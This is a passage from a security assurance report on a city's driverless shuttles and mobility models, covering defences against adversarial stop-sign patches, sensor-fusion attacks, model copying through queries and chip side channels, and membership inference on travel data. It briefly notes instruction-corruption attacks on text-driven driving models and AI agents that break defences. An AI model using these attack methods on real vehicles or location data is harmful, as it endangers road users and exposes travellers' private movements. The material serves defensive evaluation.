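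The closed-loop results are more encouraging. At one patch brightness setting, a simulated car travelling at 40 km/h missed more than half its stops without a defence and none with either version of AdROD. AdROD-I processes only 5.4 frames per second on the vehicle computer, but the car using it still missed no stops when Wu and colleagues slowed perception to between 5 and 10 updates per second. With AdROD-II, the car missed some stops at 40 km/h in those conditions. AdROD-II also cannot respond to a sign that the detector has never detected, so a patch that works from the first frame would defeat it.

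Checks between sensors depend on the attacker being unable to falsify both sources at once, an assumption set out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026). The paper suggests using hardware that proves a sensor's output is genuine, or sensors that an attacker would have to fool in different ways. Only the second helps against stickers on signs, because a camera's output is still genuine when it photographs an altered sign.

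### Whether sensor fusion makes evasion impractical

Combining sensors helps against evasion but does not always prevent it. Some engineers consider evasion mainly a problem for camera-only research models, because a vehicle with several sensors would detect conflicting readings. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* cites PhyScout, a cross-sensor check that held up against false satellite positions when the attacker left lidar and radar alone. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) states that fusion makes attacks harder and that camera patches often have limited effect on systems with several sensors, but it also cites experiments in which disturbing a single sensor misled a fused detector.

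Other experiments defeated fusion. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that Cao and colleagues designed in 2021 to fool camera and lidar together. The objects evaded every fusion detector the team tested. The paper also covers the frustum attack, in which an attacker adds false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. The camera appears to confirm the points, although they are at the wrong distance. The attack worked on all eight perception algorithms tested, and Gupta and Passerone note that five of these combined camera and lidar.

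Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried to make the camera and lidar report the same false object. They inserted matching image patches and lidar points into 400 recorded scenes, and the model detected the false car or pedestrian in 342 of them (85.5%). But they took the inserted objects from real recordings in the same dataset, so the model was responding correctly to realistic data. The experiment shows what happens once an attacker has perfectly faked an object in both sensors. To do that on a road, the attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving vehicle and synchronise them to within about a tenth of a second. An assurer should ask for the result with only the lidar points inserted, because the detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar alone and may not have needed the image patch.

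The 3D-printed objects are stronger evidence, since an attacker only has to leave one on the road. The experiments suggest that fusion makes many attacks harder but not impractical. How much harder is uncertain. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that few targeted fusion and real-world testing was limited. For the shuttles, fusion helps most with solid obstacles and helps little with a stop sign that has stickers on it.

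### Input filtering

Filters try to remove the attack before the model receives the input. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) blurs areas with abrupt changes in brightness, and Segment and Complete (SAC) finds regions that look like patches and covers them. Wu and colleagues compared these filters with other defences:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (mAP50) | SysAdv success on stop signs | Running time (undefended = 1) |
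|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 72.8% | 1 |
| JPEG | 0.537 | 75.1% | 6.7 |
| LGS | 0.472 | 52.1% | 1.1 |
| SAC | 0.558 | 72.8% | 5.6 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.557 | 65.1% | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 0.539 | 19.0% | 1 |
| AdROD-I | 0.541 | 19.5% | 13.1 |

Filters fail when the patch doesn't look the way their designers expected. The SAC filter made no difference on stop signs, but it cut the success rate of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%. With rectangular patches, the rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.5%. A smooth-textured patch succeeded more often against the LGS filter (41.4%) than against no defence (37.5%).

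Driving models that accept text need a text filter too. Teymoorianfard and colleagues changed the paths of two driving models by corrupting the models' instructions, and built a rule-based filter as a defence. It converts text to lower case, removes everything except letters and digits, tidies spaces, matches misspelt words to a small vocabulary and restores basic formatting. The filter reduced attack success on one model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8% and added almost no delay.

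The rules can also introduce errors. "2.5 metres" becomes "25 metres" unless the last step restores the decimal point, and a street name missing from the vocabulary could turn into another word. Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not handle adaptive attacks, changes of meaning or altered images.

### Stopping safely, and being stopped at will

When the other defences raise an alarm, the vehicle can fall back to a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. This usually means slowing down, pulling over and stopping with the hazard lights on.

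A stopped vehicle can still cause harm. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a driverless vehicle in Austin, Texas, that stopped near an emergency scene and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away. San Francisco's transport agency has complained of vehicles blocking fire stations. *Automated vehicles* (2026) warns that a stop on the hard shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes, and that designers often don't plan what happens after the stop. Its proposals include letting a vehicle operate only where it can stop at an acceptable risk, and letting it drive on slowly to a better place.

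The fallback also gives attackers a new target. If a shuttle stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by causing a disagreement. Protesters have stopped robotaxis with a traffic cone. Suppose somebody puts up a poster that triggers the check on a street where shuttles pass 200 times a day, and a remote operator needs five minutes to clear each stop. The city then loses almost 17 hours of shuttle time a day, even if nobody gets hurt. False alarms add to this. At one per 10,000 sign encounters, the fleet would make 1,000 needless stops a year, or about three a day.

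Attackers can trigger a fallback without attacking perception. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) simulates a parked transmitter that sends 1,000 junk messages a second to vehicles that can process only 600, so the vehicles lose the junction's signal timings. After half a second without a valid message and a one-second handover, they either make a controlled stop or continue with simpler cruise control. Even without the attack, only about 30% of messages arrived, so vehicles sometimes lost the timings. The simulation therefore compares each attack run with an attack-free run under the same fallback policy. The city should make the same comparison when it counts needless stops.

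A graded response to conflicting inputs reduces disruption. If only the map or only the camera shows a stop sign, the shuttle can treat the junction as if it had one, which delays it by a few seconds. If the camera detects an obstacle that lidar doesn't, the shuttle can slow to 15 km/h, from which it can stop in about 3 metres, and check again. It would stop completely only if the sensors still conflicted over an obstacle in its path. The city should also limit how much service one altered object may disrupt, and test against that limit as it does against missed signs.

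### Why many published defences failed

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They usually failed because their designers had tested them against old attacks. An attacker who knows about a filter will look for an adversarial patch that still works despite it.

The comparison table above has this weakness, because Wu and colleagues designed those patches for the undefended detector. So does the 85.7% accuracy under attack that Saxena and colleagues report for traffic signs, because their patches also targeted the undefended model. The certificate provides a lower limit, so accuracy on their test images against the best possible patch of that size must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%.

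Some defences look strong because of gradient masking, where they hide the information a search needs without removing the model's weakness. For example, a filter might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so a search that calculates the effect of tiny changes gets zero almost everywhere and stops. The model may be just as easy to fool with slightly larger changes, and a pattern prepared on a copy without the filter may still work. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks that don't use gradients can often break a defence. Testers should therefore suspect gradient masking if an attack that only observes outputs does better than one with full access to the model.

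The absence of a published attack is weak evidence that a defence works. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers rarely get credit for breaking a single defence, so they tend to publish attacks that break eight or more at once. A less prominent defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it.

### Running an adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation tests the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. For the shuttles, it could follow these steps:

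1. Give the testers the complete design, including filters, checks and thresholds. Withhold only the random numbers that the software draws while driving.
2. Attack the whole system at once. If a check looks for disagreement, the search must hide the sign and keep the disagreement low.
3. Replace any step that blocks the search with a smooth approximation, and average over any random steps. Then test the resulting patterns on the real system.
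4. Try several kinds of attack, including ones that don't use gradients, and increase the effort until success stops rising.
5. Report clean accuracy, false alarms and running time with the attack results.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations in its field don't report false alarms, and points out that a defence which stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. The same is true of a defence on a shuttle. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score defences for vision systems on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and efficiency. An assurer should read these scores separately, because speed doesn't make up for being vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

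Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against an adaptive attacker, who generated stand-ins for its random detectors and searched for a patch that fooled them all. With two stand-ins, the patches succeeded in 24.1% to 25.7% of cases, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary attack. With ten, they succeeded in 15.3% to 18.4%. A second attack, which also tried to suppress disagreement between the detectors, did no better.

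The search for a patch probably stopped well short of the best one, so the 25.7% is a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Wu and colleagues conclude instead that AdROD is robust, because it is hard to find one patch that fools many detectors. But an attacker with ten stand-ins can do everything that an attacker with two can, and so should do at least as well. The patches made with ten stand-ins fooled even the undefended detector only 22% to 33% of the time, down from about 62%. The city would need a longer search, preferably by testers who didn't design the defence.

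### AI agents as testers

AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent is given a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and has to produce images that defeat the defence. In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as exercises but 37% of those in researchers' original code. On the original code, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% and the newer Opus 4 broke 30%. These models are more than a year old, so current agents can probably break more.

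Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini*, coding agents used a library of more than 30 known attacks on language models to develop new ones that worked better. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write both attacks and defences for driving software over eight rounds. The defending agent found ways to recover from particular attacks, but the experiment did not establish lasting robustness.

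The city could run such agents after every software update, using the same amount of computing each time so that results stay comparable. A successful attack would show that the defence can fail, and engineers could then try the attack on a real shuttle. If the agents failed, that would be only weak evidence of safety, since the 2025 agents also failed against 63% of the defences in original code. Human testers are still necessary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that experts routinely break language-model defences that automated attacks could not.

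## Measuring how easily a model can be copied, and limiting it

The city's claim about altered signs assumes that the attacker cannot study the shuttles' model. A good copy would undermine that assumption, so the city needs to know how closely an outsider could copy the model and how much the copy would help the attacker.

### What counts as a copy

People copy models for different purposes, and each purpose has its own measure:

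| Aim | Measure | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | How often the copy is right, compared with the original | A rival who wants to offer the same service |
| Fidelity | How often the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong | Someone preparing an evasion attack |
| Recovery of the parameters | The largest difference between a recovered parameter and the true one | Someone who wants the model itself |

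Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give formulas for the first two. For an original f, a copy g, and N test inputs x with correct answers y:

Accuracy = (number of inputs for which g(x) = y) / N

Fidelity = (number of inputs for which g(x) = f(x)) / N

If the original and the copy each label 950 of 1,000 signs correctly, fidelity is 100% when they make the same 50 mistakes and 90% when they mislabel entirely different signs. Evasion exploits a model's mistakes, so fidelity matters more than accuracy for safety.

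However, fidelity on ordinary signs can be misleading. Two models that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of signs, even if they were developed independently. A public detector could therefore score 98% without being a copy. Testers should measure fidelity on difficult images, such as small, dirty or partly covered signs, where independently trained models tend to disagree.

The strongest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, which Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, define with two tolerances:

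P(|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, for example, the two models' scores differ by at most 0.01 on at least 99.9% of inputs. Two models can meet this standard with different parameters. In many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

The largest error in any single parameter is a poor guide to how closely a copy behaves like the original. Coqueret and colleagues copied a network with 935,370 parameters. At least one copied parameter was off by about 4, which is a huge error for a weight, but the copy still agreed with the original on 97.2% of test images.

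### Copying a model from its answers

The simplest way to copy a model is to train another one on its outputs. Papernot and colleagues first showed that an attacker could use such a copy to prepare evasion attacks on the original. Another early attack, Knockoff Nets, didn't require images related to the model's task.

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, 13 of which used German traffic signs. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, but attacks without any real images usually needed millions. Copies were better when the target returned a probability for each class rather than just a label. Starting the copy from a model already trained on similar images also helped.

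An assurer can't take a figure for the shuttles from this work. Oliynyk and colleagues consider two attacks comparable only if the attackers start with the same knowledge, and their largest group of comparable attacks covers at most 11 papers. The papers also set different limits, from 0.01 to 0.9, on how much the image could change when they measured the transfer of evasion attacks. Larger changes fool models more easily, so a high transfer rate may reflect a generous limit rather than a good copy. None of the 47 papers tested newer architectures such as vision transformers.

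On the city platform, the journey planner is more exposed to copying than the shuttles because anyone can query it. Someone who copies it could also work out what it rewards, which would help them game it. The shuttles give outsiders very little information, since someone holding up signs beside the road learns only whether a shuttle stops. At one sign a minute, 50,000 queries would take 35 days without a break. But someone who buys a scrapped shuttle can feed images to its computer much faster, and can also examine the chip.

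### Reading a model from its chip

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Engineers call such unintended signals side channels. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results in small steps, each involving only a few weights. An attacker who knows the inputs can therefore predict how the signal would vary for each possible value of a weight, and see which prediction best fits the measurements. The signal is faint, so this takes many measurements.

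Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues applied this method in *BarraCUDA* (2023; final version at USENIX Security 2025) to two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for running neural networks in devices such as cameras and robots. The attacker needs physical access to the board, knowledge of the network's architecture and an identical board to prepare on. The team also removed the heatsinks.

The researchers report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters, on the older board, the Jetson Nano. This took up to 20 million measurements over ten days. On the Jetson Orin Nano, they needed at most 3 million measurements and one day, but recovered only 316 parameters from the first layer. Deeper layers on that board process four weights at a time, which leaves about 4 billion combinations to check.

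Computing each parameter on the Jetson Nano took about six minutes once the measurements were ready. At that rate, 5 million parameters would take one computer 57 years, but 1,000 computers could finish in three weeks. BarraCUDA describes a complete copy as beyond the team's own means but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

Measurement already takes less effort than it once did. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that perform most of the computation in modern neural networks. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 measurements on average, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small test network. They chose the network's inputs, which made the task easier.

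Kraken also reports picking up signals from a desktop graphics card running a language model, from a metre away and through glass. The attack used 2 million measurements and assumed that seven neighbouring weights were already known. In three trials, the true value of the eighth weight ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. The paper describes this attack as not yet practical. Its point about fine-tuned models is a more immediate concern, because a developer who adapts a public model often changes only a small share of the weights, which leaves an attacker far fewer to recover.

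None of these experiments used a vehicle. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists autonomous vehicles, cameras and drones as particularly exposed because people can get at the hardware. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) describes another route, through software already inside the vehicle. An entertainment app that shares a chip with the perception system may be able to read the chip's temperature, power use and clock speed without special permission. These readings can reveal which model is running and sometimes its architecture, information that an attacker using BarraCUDA must already have.

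Engineers can't turn these readings off, because the vehicle needs them to avoid overheating. How much the readings reveal on a real vehicle is unknown. Aaryan and Zhou took their own measurements on a workstation, and they consider BarraCUDA relevant to vehicles by analogy.

### How much a copy helps an attacker

Extraction affects reliability only when the copy helps with another attack. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an attacker can analyse a copy offline, free of the original's access controls and usage limits. A faithful copy therefore gives an attacker who had only black-box access to the original something close to white-box access.

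The benefit of limiting copying depends on how well attacks transfer without a copy. In Ma and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, SIB rarely transferred to other detectors, so a copy would have helped an attacker a great deal. DiffSign transferred much better, so a copy might have added little. Transfer between complete driving models is uncertain. Fernandez and colleagues found strong transfer, but *Survey on Security Attacks in Connected and Autonomous Vehicular Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which transfer failed. The survey suggests that models that output a number may behave differently from classifiers.

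The city can answer the question for its shuttles with a surrogate comparison test. Testers design one set of sticker patterns using a public detector, another using an extracted copy of the shuttles' model, and a third using the model itself, then try each set on the shuttles. All three sets get the same search effort, sticker area, distances and definition of success. A separate team makes the copy using only what an outsider could obtain, and repeats the work with different numbers of queries to show how the danger grows as an attacker makes more of them.

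Suppose the shuttles miss the sign on 4% of passes with patterns from the public detector, 22% with patterns from the copy and 30% with patterns from their own model. The copy then closes this share of the gap between the black-box and white-box results:

(22 − 4) / (30 − 4) ≈ 69%

If the black-box and white-box results had been nearly the same, copying would hardly affect safety, and the city could treat it as a commercial problem. The test needs enough patterns to show a difference. If each of 60 patterns from each source got one pass, rates of 4% and 22% would mean about 2 and 13 misses, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Rates of 4% and 8% would mean about 2 and 5 misses, which could easily be due to chance.

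No one appears to have published a run of this complete test on a driving system. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that attackers can reconstruct object detectors and path planners for driving from the models' outputs. That makes copying plausible, but it doesn't show how much a copy improves an evasion attack on a vehicle.

The nearest experiment is by Coqueret and colleagues, who combined queries with emissions from a microcontroller, a small, simple chip. They copied several classifiers of everyday images, including a shortened version of MobileNet with 5,234 parameters. The MobileNet copy agreed with the original on 88.4% of test images. Inputs designed using this copy fooled the original 97.3% to 98.6% of the time in the detailed results, depending on the search method, though the abstract gives 95.8%. These rates are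 close to white-box performance.

A copy trained only on the model's answers reached just 21.1% fidelity, but the comparison is unfair because the queries were random inputs. An attacker with real photographs would probably do much better. The side-channel results are also somewhat idealised, because they assume that every reading of the emissions is correct. A single reading was right 85.9% of the time, and it took seven readings to exceed 99%. Coqueret and colleagues took their figure for an ordinary surrogate from an earlier paper, so their own experiment did not test a public surrogate.

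The city can run part of the test without copying anything. Someone with a scrapped shuttle may have last year's model, so the testers can design patterns against that model and try them on this year's. This shows how long a stolen model stays useful.

### Defences and their limits

An operator can make answers less informative by rounding them, adding noise or returning labels without scores. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, describe the goal as making the copy differ as much as possible from the original while keeping the loss to honest users below a set limit. That limit is low for a journey planner, which can withhold the scores it used to rank the options but must give travellers the actual route and price.

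Coqueret and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues that recovered a network's hidden layers from labels alone, although later work found that the number of queries needed for some neurons grows exponentially with the network's depth. Adding noise to the answers is weak protection if the system generates new noise each time, because an attacker who repeats a request 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise by a factor of ten. The operator can prevent this by always returning the same altered answer to the same request.

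Query limits slow copying. If a copy takes 50,000 requests and each account may make 100 a day, copying takes 500 days with one account but only ten with 50. Detection tools such as PRADA flag suspicious patterns of queries, but they have to distinguish a copier from a travel website that sends thousands of legitimate requests, and a copier who asks about realistic journeys will be hard to spot. Neither query limits nor detection tools affect someone who has the chip that runs the model.

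A watermark is a set of unusual answers that the owner trains into a model so that they can identify a copy later. *MEA-Defender* (2024) points out that ordinary watermarks typically don't carry over to a copy trained on the model's answers, because the copier's queries differ from the inputs that carry the watermark. The paper proposes a watermark designed to survive copying. Even a perfect watermark only helps to prove a theft after it has happened. It may help the planner's owner in a dispute with a rival, but it doesn't protect the shuttles from an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it only to design stickers.

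Developers can protect the chip itself by shuffling the order of the calculations or by masking, which mixes the data with random numbers so that the emissions no longer follow the secret values. Both make the attack harder, but BarraCUDA warns that such protection can slow the software, which matters in a vehicle that has to react in time. Metal shielding should stop eavesdropping from a distance, according to Kraken, but it is less effective against someone who can open the device.

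Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A bus operator can do that in a locked depot, but not after selling a shuttle. The city should therefore keep track of spare computers and erase or destroy the ones it scraps.

### Whether secrecy counts as a safety measure

Secrecy makes attacks harder, and *Survey on Security Attacks in Connected and Autonomous Vehicular Systems* recommends hiding the structure and settings of driving models. But a leak would expose all 50 shuttles, the operator might never notice it, and nobody could reverse it. Cryptographers avoid this problem by designing systems in which only a short key has to stay secret, because they can quickly replace it if it leaks. Developers would have to retrain and retest a leaked detector, and the new one may be vulnerable to the same patterns.

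In the invented test results above, the city's claim depends entirely on keeping the model secret. The public-surrogate result of 4% meets the claim's 5% limit, but the white-box result is 30%. If vehicles pass each altered sign 200 times before a crew restores it, ten altered signs would cause 80 misses a year at 4% and 600 at 30%, and the city was prepared to accept 100.

A risk assessment can hide this dependence. Keeping the model secret delays only the person who designs the first effective pattern. Under the attack-potential method, the city's sticker attack scores 5 points for an attacker who copies a published pattern. Adding the method's maximum of 11 points for secret knowledge of the target would lower the attack's feasibility rating from high to medium, even though this attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

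The city can reasonably count that delay when it estimates how soon an attack might appear, but it should not count it when deciding whether the shuttles can cope with one. It should base that decision on the white-box result, and at 30% the detector needs more work. If the city runs the service in the meantime, its claim should state that it holds only while the model remains secret, and name the person responsible for withdrawing the claim after a leak.

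## Measuring what models reveal about travellers, and limiting it

Someone who can query a model may also learn about the people whose records it was trained on. The worst case on the city platform is the hospital demand model, because finding that someone's records are in its training data reveals that the person was a patient. Withdrawing that model removes one risk, but the city still needs to know how much its journey planner and published figures reveal.

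### Why movement data identifies people

Removing names from trip records does not make them anonymous, because few people share the same combination of places and times. Thousands of people may leave a suburb at eight in the morning, but perhaps only one also visits a particular clinic on Tuesdays and a particular gym on Thursdays. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, cite a finding that four points in space and time are enough to single out 95% of people. Someone who learns four such points about a neighbour can find the neighbour's record and read the rest of it.

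Removing coordinates and dates from location data doesn't protect travellers much either. YJMob100K is a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan over 75 days, with relative positions and day numbers in place of coordinates and dates. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) compared its crowded and empty areas with population data for Japan's ten largest cities, trying every rotation and reflection. Nagoya fitted best. Five weekdays on which people moved as they do at weekends matched only one run of public holidays, so the data had to start on 15 September 2019. An unusually quiet Saturday was the day of Typhoon Hagibis. The data places people only in 500-metre cells, but a home cell and a work cell together are often enough to single someone out.

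Matching of this kind has already harmed people. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a senior priest who resigned after a group matched his phone's data with location data from a dating app and outed him.

### Membership inference on a model

Membership inference tests whether a person's trips were in a model's training data, using the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. In stronger versions, the tester trains comparison models, known as shadow models, some with the person's trips and some without, and measures each group's error on those trips. If the error is typically 2 with the trips and 3 without them, and the real model's error is 2.1, the person was probably in its training data.

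In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted this test to models that recommend the next place to visit, using check-ins from Foursquare and Gowalla. The attacks did much better than chance, and worked better on single visits than on whole trips. Visits to places that few people went to were the easiest to confirm. The attacker needed to query the model with the target's user ID and receive a score for every place, which a business partner of the operator might be able to do. The attacks also work after the operator has deleted the training data, because the model still contains traces of it.

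Demand forecasting models can also leak information about individuals, though they are a less obvious target because they predict totals rather than one person's next stop. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) found that attacks combining all of a user's records often identified every user correctly, in tests on two types of forecasting model. Neither of their datasets came from transport, but the finding matters for a hospital transport service, where one patient may account for dozens of trips.

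### How to read an attack result

Suppose an attack flags 70% of the people who were in the training data (its hit rate) and 10% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate). An attacker tries it on 10,000 residents, of whom 100 (1%) are patients in the training data. It flags 70 patients and 990 other people, so only 70 of the 1,060 people flagged, or about 6.6%, were in the training data.

Another attack might find only 20% of the patients but have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would flag 20 patients and about 10 others, so two thirds of the people it flags would be patients. Despite its lower hit rate, this attack is far more dangerous to the people it flags. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) therefore measures privacy risk by the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate, which focuses on people an attacker can identify with confidence.

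If the attacker in the first example already has a shortlist on which half the people are patients, the same attack is correct for 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5% of the people it flags, so the 6.6% does not show that the model is safe.

Many papers report only the AUC, which is the probability that the attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Because the AUC is an average, it can hide serious leaks. If an attack identifies 10% of the travellers in the training data with certainty and can only guess about the rest, the AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is close to the score for guessing.

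Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, testers must see no false alarms among 3,000 non-members to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Membership inference on published counts

A table showing how many people were in each place in each hour contains no individual records, so organisations often treat it as safe to share. Earlier attacks on such tables required movement records from the same area for at least as many real people as the table covered, so companies could dismiss the attacks as unrealistic. The attack by Guan and colleagues does not need other people's records, but the attacker must know some of the target's visits.

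The attacker uses the published table to estimate where, when and how often people travel, then generates artificial travellers who follow those patterns. The attacker builds practice tables from these travellers, includes the target's known visits in half of the tables, and trains a classifier to detect which tables include them. The attacker then uses the classifier to predict whether the published table includes the target's visits.

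On unprotected tables covering 1,000 people, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.99, both with phone records from a Latin American city and with tweets from Milan. Part of the reason is that if the table records nobody at a place during an hour when the target was there, the target cannot be in the table. Replacing every count of five or less with zero lowered the AUC to below 0.55 but erased 99% of the non-zero entries.

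These figures come from tests in which the target was in half of the tables, so the warning about base rates applies. One person is also harder to detect in a table of 100,000 people than in one of 1,000. But a table for a hospital service would cover a small group, and being in it would reveal something sensitive about a person.

### Reconstruction of trips

In membership inference, the attacker needs a guess to test, while a reconstruction attack produces the places or the route itself. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes the two as ends of a continuum, because both exploit what a model has memorised. Cai and colleagues queried a recommender about ten users, starting from 100 random places. The model returned the user's most visited place 32.5% of the time, although that place made up 18.7% of the users' data. Averaging the scores over many queries can therefore reveal where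 someone probably lives or works.

Some reconstruction needs no trained model. Insurers and researchers often collect signals from cars but leave out the satellite positions to protect drivers. In *CANTraj*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the routes of 94 drivers from the remaining signals and a road map. Given the starting point and heading, they recovered 87% of five-minute routes from speed and steering, and 56% from speed alone. They counted a route as recovered if the reconstruction came within 50 metres of at least 80% of it. Rounding the steering angle to 10 degrees or the speed to 1 metre per second left the attacks largely effective. The attacks require a known starting point, but an insurer usually has its customer's home address.

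### What mobility models memorise

An operator can also measure how much a model has memorised before anybody attacks it. The usual measure, exposure, comes from work on language models that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Testers plant a made-up secret, such as a random ID number, in the training data. After training, they rank it against all other possible secrets of the same form by the probability that the model assigns to each:

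exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Here |R| is the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, a planted secret that ranks first has an exposure of 10 − 0 = 10 bits. One that ranks 512th has an exposure of 10 − 9 = 1 bit, which is about what chance would give.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) argue in *Secrets Everywhere* that this test doesn't suit movement data. A language model doesn't need to learn a random ID number to model language, so a high score for one is clear evidence of memorisation. A commute, however, is both the secret and the thing the model is supposed to learn. Random sequences of places also make poor comparisons, because a model will rate a trip that jumps across the city every half hour as unlikely whether or not it has memorised anything. One score for a planted secret also doesn't show which travellers are at risk.

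They instead score each training trajectory against at least 100 real ones that the model has not seen, all with a similar pattern of movement. They recalculate exposure against these comparisons and add two measures. Preference is the rank divided by |R|, so a value near 0 suggests memorisation. Magnitude is the gap between the model's score for the training trajectory and its average score for the comparisons.

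Preference depends on the number of candidates, as exposure does, although Kouam and colleagues say it does not. First place among 1,024 candidates gives 10 bits of exposure and a preference of 0.001, while first place among 128 gives 7 bits and 0.008. Exposure is −log₂(preference), so the two always put travellers in the same order. The real improvement is the use of realistic comparisons.

They trained seven models on each of three public datasets, using 2,000 three-day trajectories at a time. The table gives the results for a simple neural network. If the network had memorised nothing, about 10% of the training trajectories would rank in the top tenth of their comparison group.

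| Dataset | People | Correct next-place predictions | Training trajectories in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Telecom | 6,132 | 73.2% | 21.8% |
| Shenzhen Urban | 78,591 | 89.7% | 67% |
| YJMob100K | 99,610 | 18.2% | 88.9% |

The paper's introduction reports strong signs of memorisation in up to 85% of training trajectories in some settings. The models retained individual places most strongly, pairs such as home and workplace less, and four-hour stretches of a day least. Small models were not safer. Graph-Flashback, which had the fewest internal units, was the least accurate model and had the highest average exposure on the Shenzhen data, at 5.07 bits.

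People with regular routines were the most exposed. On the Shenzhen data, the network memorised people who stayed put and returned to the same places far more than people who explored. Cai and colleagues found that unusual records were the most vulnerable. The two findings are compatible because a person can have both a regular routine and unusual records. For example, a dialysis patient who travels from a quiet street to the same clinic three times a week has a strict routine and visits places that few others do.

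More strongly memorised trajectories were also generally easier to extract. Kouam and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and counted the attempts it took to find the rest. The link between memorisation and extraction was clear in the Shanghai data and weaker in the other datasets. Outside Shanghai, it nearly disappeared when the attacker tried to infer a workplace from a home.

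The shares in the table may overstate memorisation. The training trajectories were the most typical of their groups, so a model might favour them even without memorising them. On YJMob100K, 2,000 trajectories had to cover 30,785 locations, so many comparison trips probably passed through places the model had never seen. An operator who repeats this audit should add a control by scoring the same trajectory with a model trained without it.

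### Synthetic trips

Some organisations generate artificial trips so that they don't have to share real ones. Bouras and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on four such generators, with full access to each model. The attacks' AUC was 0.70 for MoveSim and between 0.49 and 0.51 for LSTM-TrajGAN, DiffTraj and Diff-RNTraj. None of the trajectory generators they reviewed had been tested this way before.

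The MoveSim result shows that artificial trips can reveal real ones. The other three results are weaker evidence of safety, because each generator was tested against only one simple attack. The last two tests used 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, so chance alone can easily shift the AUC by 0.01, as much as completely exposing 2% of the travellers would.

### Differential privacy and its price

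Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. It works by adding randomness, for example to published counts or to each step of a model's training. A computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To see what this means for an attacker, let D include the target's record, let D′ leave it out, and let S be all the outputs that would lead the attacker to say "this person was in the data". The probability on the left is then the hit rate and the one on the right is the false-alarm rate:

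hit rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

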